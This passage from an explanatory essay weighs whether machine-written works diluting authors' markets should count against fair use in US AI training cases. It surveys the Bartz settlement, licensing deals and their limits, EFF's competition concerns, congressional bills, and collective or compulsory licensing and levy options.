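In New York too, if Judge Stein accepted that machine-written novels substitute for human ones, authors could argue that their unpaid licensing fees also count as harm. The RIAA brief cites a 2014 Second Circuit ruling that lost licensing revenue counts "when the use serves as a substitute for the original". In September, OpenAI (2026) asked him to reject both market dilution and lost licensing fees, and argued against each separately.

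Authors wouldn't need that extra step. Suppose the novelist would have charged $500 to license her six books. She can't cite the missing $500 as harm, but if she proves she lost enough sales to dilution, the fair use defence fails, the developer needs her permission, and she can charge the $500. A dilution ruling would thus produce the payment that the courts in *Kadrey* and *Bartz* declined to require.

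The argument isn't circular, because the novelist's lost sales exist whether or not anyone owes her a fee. If dilution is a valid harm, critics can't fairly object to the payment itself, since infringement normally leads to paying for permission. Their stronger objection is that the licence would cover the whole training copy, and therefore also the work the model does for chemists and newsrooms, which doesn't take readers from novelists.

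### What Anthropic paid for in *Bartz*

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' class action in *Bartz*, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and the remaining claims concerned Anthropic's pirated library, so the $3,000 is not the price of training a model on a book. BakerHostetler quotes his finding that the company "had no entitlement to use pirated copies" for that library.

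A developer that bought every book and scanned it would have faced no such claim. The settlement therefore doesn't show that training requires a licence, and it is unrelated to dilution, a theory Judge Alsup rejected. It shows that a payment per book adds up quickly when a company has copied hundreds of thousands of books.

### Who could afford to license

EFF expects a licensing requirement to leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) announced on 30 October that EFF had filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation as well. They argued that the outcome affects billions of people who aren't represented in the case, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities.

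The best evidence for this forecast is in EFF's *Concord* brief and concerns open datasets. A lack of training data once kept many researchers out of generative AI. Nonprofits and volunteers then collected text and images from the open web, including copyrighted material, and gave them away. The brief cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64 per cent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from one small nonprofit, Common Crawl. One of them was GPT-3, from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT.

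Licensing such a collection would mean finding the owners of web pages that Common Crawl copied more than ten years ago, which EFF calls virtually impossible. EFF also quotes a 2023 warning from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, that the amount and quality of data needed "may impact the ability of new players to enter the market". It adds that models would get worse if developers left out material they couldn't license, for example if a model that doctors use lacked scientific papers.

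The music organisations' reply applies only to the largest companies. They note that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and can obviously afford to pay songwriters. But a university laboratory can't, and Anthropic's ability to pay is part of EFF's argument. The Justice Department makes the same forecast about competition as EFF.

EFF's evidence shows that free data helped many developers, but it doesn't show how many would have given up without it. Most small developers already lack the computing power to train the largest models, and many build on models that bigger companies have trained and released. Licensing might hurt these developers indirectly if the bigger companies released fewer models or charged for them.

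The forecast is also a stronger argument against a general duty to license than against dilution in particular. The Copyright Office and Judge Chhabria both left room for noncommercial research, so a university that trained a model to study language would have a good defence under either view. A start-up selling a writing tool would lack that defence and would face the same claims as OpenAI with much less money.

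Rejecting the theory wouldn't remove the problem either. EFF acknowledges elsewhere that companies may buy licences because fighting in court is risky, and that these private deals will favour the firms that are richest and entered the market first. As long as the law is uncertain, small companies that can't afford licences have to risk being sued.

### Whether enough of the data is for sale

The recording industry says that AI companies are already paying for training data. Its brief lists these deals, among others:

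- Universal and Warner have licensed music to Stability AI and Udio, which make music generators.
- Klay Vision has licences from all three major record companies for a platform "trained entirely on licensed music".
- The music publisher Kobalt has licensed its catalogue to ElevenLabs.
- The publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner have made AI licensing deals with the lyrics service Musixmatch.
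- OpenAI has agreements with the Associated Press, Vox Media, Time and The Atlantic, and Amazon has one with the New York Times.

Companies rarely disclose what they pay, so most published figures are estimates for the whole market. The RIAA brief cites an estimate of $3.59 billion in 2025 and $23 billion by 2034, but this covers AI training datasets in general and may include more than copyright licences. Kohl, in *On Neutral Ground*, a column for the advertising trade, writes that AI companies committed $2.9 billion in licensing fees in 2025 to "a relatively small number of large publishers". Woahn (2026), in *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, warned academic publishers not to expect a windfall.

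The Copyright Office concluded that markets for licensing training data exist or are likely to develop, especially for music, and that a market "need not be long-standing or exhaustive" to count. Developers can still argue that no such market exists for much of the data they use.

Matthew Sag argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that only owners of large collections can license to AI companies, and that together they own far too little to meet the companies' needs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), which Sag reports would take the New York Times about 316,000 years to write. Any single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating a license for it costs more than the license is worth. A publisher with thousands of titles can overcome this problem, but most people who have written something online can't.

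Sag also questions what AI companies are buying in the best-known licensing deals. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue anyone for copying them, so Google and OpenAI are paying it for reliable access. The agreements with Axel Springer and News Corp cover paywalled articles and the right to summarise them for users. The Department of Justice likewise says that publishers can still sell access to paywalled and current material even if training is fair use. It takes no position on whether licensing everything would be feasible.

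Both sides seem to be right about licensing, but for different material. Three companies control much of the world's recorded music, so the developer of a music generator can license most of what it needs from a handful of owners, but the developer of a general-purpose language model can't. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) distinguishes between licensing millions of rights, which is sometimes possible, and licensing billions, which isn't.

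But a dilution ruling would probably require far fewer licences than Sag's figures suggest. Someone who posted advice about a leaking tap on a forum has no sales to lose, so she couldn't show dilution, though she might have a claim if unpaid licence fees counted as harm. The ruling would mostly affect people who sell their work, and rightsholders can reasonably say that books, songs and news are much easier to license than the entire web.

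Developers would still have to find those works, and articles and recipes by professional writers are scattered among billions of other pages in Common Crawl. Judge Chhabria expected news and gardening guides to be among the works most at risk. A cautious developer might exclude whole categories of website to avoid a few owners who could prove a loss.

### Courts or Congress

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that even if AI is hurting authors, Congress should decide what to do about it. In the Betamax case, the Supreme Court told judges to be "circumspect" about widening copyright owners' rights when a new technology appears. EFF says the publishers want Judge Lee to do what the Court warned against by adopting a new theory of copyright based on speculation.

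However, Congress has already told judges to deal with new technology in fair use cases. A House committee's report on the 1976 Act explains that Congress didn't want to freeze the doctrine "during a period of rapid technological change", and that courts "must be free to adapt" it case by case. The Justice Department quotes this passage to support OpenAI, but it is at least as useful to the other side, because a judge who counts dilution as market harm can say she is adapting fair use to new circumstances, as Congress intended.

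The Betamax ruling doesn't support waiting for Congress as clearly as EFF suggests, either. The Court applied the fair use factors to a machine Congress hadn't planned for and decided that recording a programme to watch later was lawful, rather than leaving home taping to legislators. Judge Lee has to do the same with language models. She must decide which market effects count, because the statute requires her to consider "the effect of the use" without defining it.

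Whichever side loses in court can ask Congress to change the law, so much of this dispute is about which side should have to. EFF would put that burden on authors, while Jacqueline Charlesworth would put it on AI developers because she thinks Congress should decide whether to give them an exemption.

A stronger argument for EFF would be that Congress is better equipped than a court to address harm from copying hundreds of thousands of works at once. A judge can decide only whether one defendant's copying was fair, while Congress can set a price for the copying, exempt universities and small companies, and divide the money among authors who could never prove their individual losses.

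### Bills and proposals

Congress hadn't used those powers by December 2026. In *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, Giella (2026) describes several bills that will lapse unless they pass before the session ends in early January. None would set a rule on dilution.

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners inspect a developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2025, and it reached the House in January 2026. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February, also aims at transparency, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026). Training records would help the novelist prove that a developer had copied her mysteries, but would not help her prove that she lost readers as a result.

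Three other proposals go further. Giella reports that the COPIED Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would each make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. If Congress passed a broad version of that rule, authors wouldn't need the dilution theory, because they could win without showing any effect on the market.

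The White House does not want Congress to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. It published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, and Alston & Bird lists copyright among the notable differences between them. *Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the administration believes training is lawful but thinks courts should settle the matter. The administration also suggests that Congress make collective licensing easier without deciding whether anyone needs a licence.

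McDermott (2025), in *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft*, reported that Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing in July 2025 that Congress must step in. Lee told the same hearing that no legislation was needed until more courts had ruled. Courts are getting more cases to rule on. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

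### Other ways to pay authors

Congress could also replace one-to-one negotiation with another arrangement. The main options differ in who sets the price and whether a copyright owner can refuse.

| Arrangement | Who sets the price | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | The owner and the developer | Yes |
| Voluntary collective licence | An organisation bargaining for many owners | Yes, by not joining |
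| Compulsory licence | A public body or the law itself | No |
| Opt-out | Nobody, as training is free by default | Yes, by objecting in time |

Under a voluntary collective licence, a developer would deal with one organisation instead of thousands of publishers. The White House framework suggests protecting these organisations from antitrust law, which could otherwise treat rival publishers who agree on a price as a cartel. But developers would have little reason to pay for a licence if courts held that they could train without one, and the White House wants Congress to stay out of that question.

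A compulsory licence would address EFF's worry about a veto, since no publisher could withhold permission. American law already has one for digital radio, which can play recordings without asking each owner as long as it pays a set rate. SoundExchange, one of the groups behind the RIAA brief, collects the money. Some copyright owners, however, value the power to refuse more than the fee.

Any scheme that covers many owners also has to divide the money. Music societies can pay songwriters according to what people play, but Sag points out that nobody can reliably tell which books shaped a model's output. He thinks an equivalent body for language models could do no better than split the money equally. Suppose it collected $3.6 billion, about one year of the market by the RIAA's figure, and divided it evenly across 15 trillion tokens. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so it would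 earn roughly $31, and the harbour pilot novelist would get less than $200 for all six of her books.

In 1992 Congress got around the tracing problem by putting a small royalty on digital audio recorders and blank media and dividing the proceeds according to record sales and airplay, without tracking what anyone had taped. An AI levy could similarly pay authors according to their book sales. Most of the money would then go to the best-selling authors, whom Judge Chhabria expected dilution to hurt least, and very little to the unknown authors he was worried about.

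The European Union adopted an opt-out for commercial text and data mining in 2019, but that hasn't ended the argument there. AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026* says that the European Parliament called for sweeping reform in March. An opt-out would also do little about dilution, because a model trained on every mystery except the novelist's six could still write competing ones. A licence would pay her for the copying but leave just as many machine-written mysteries on sale beside hers.
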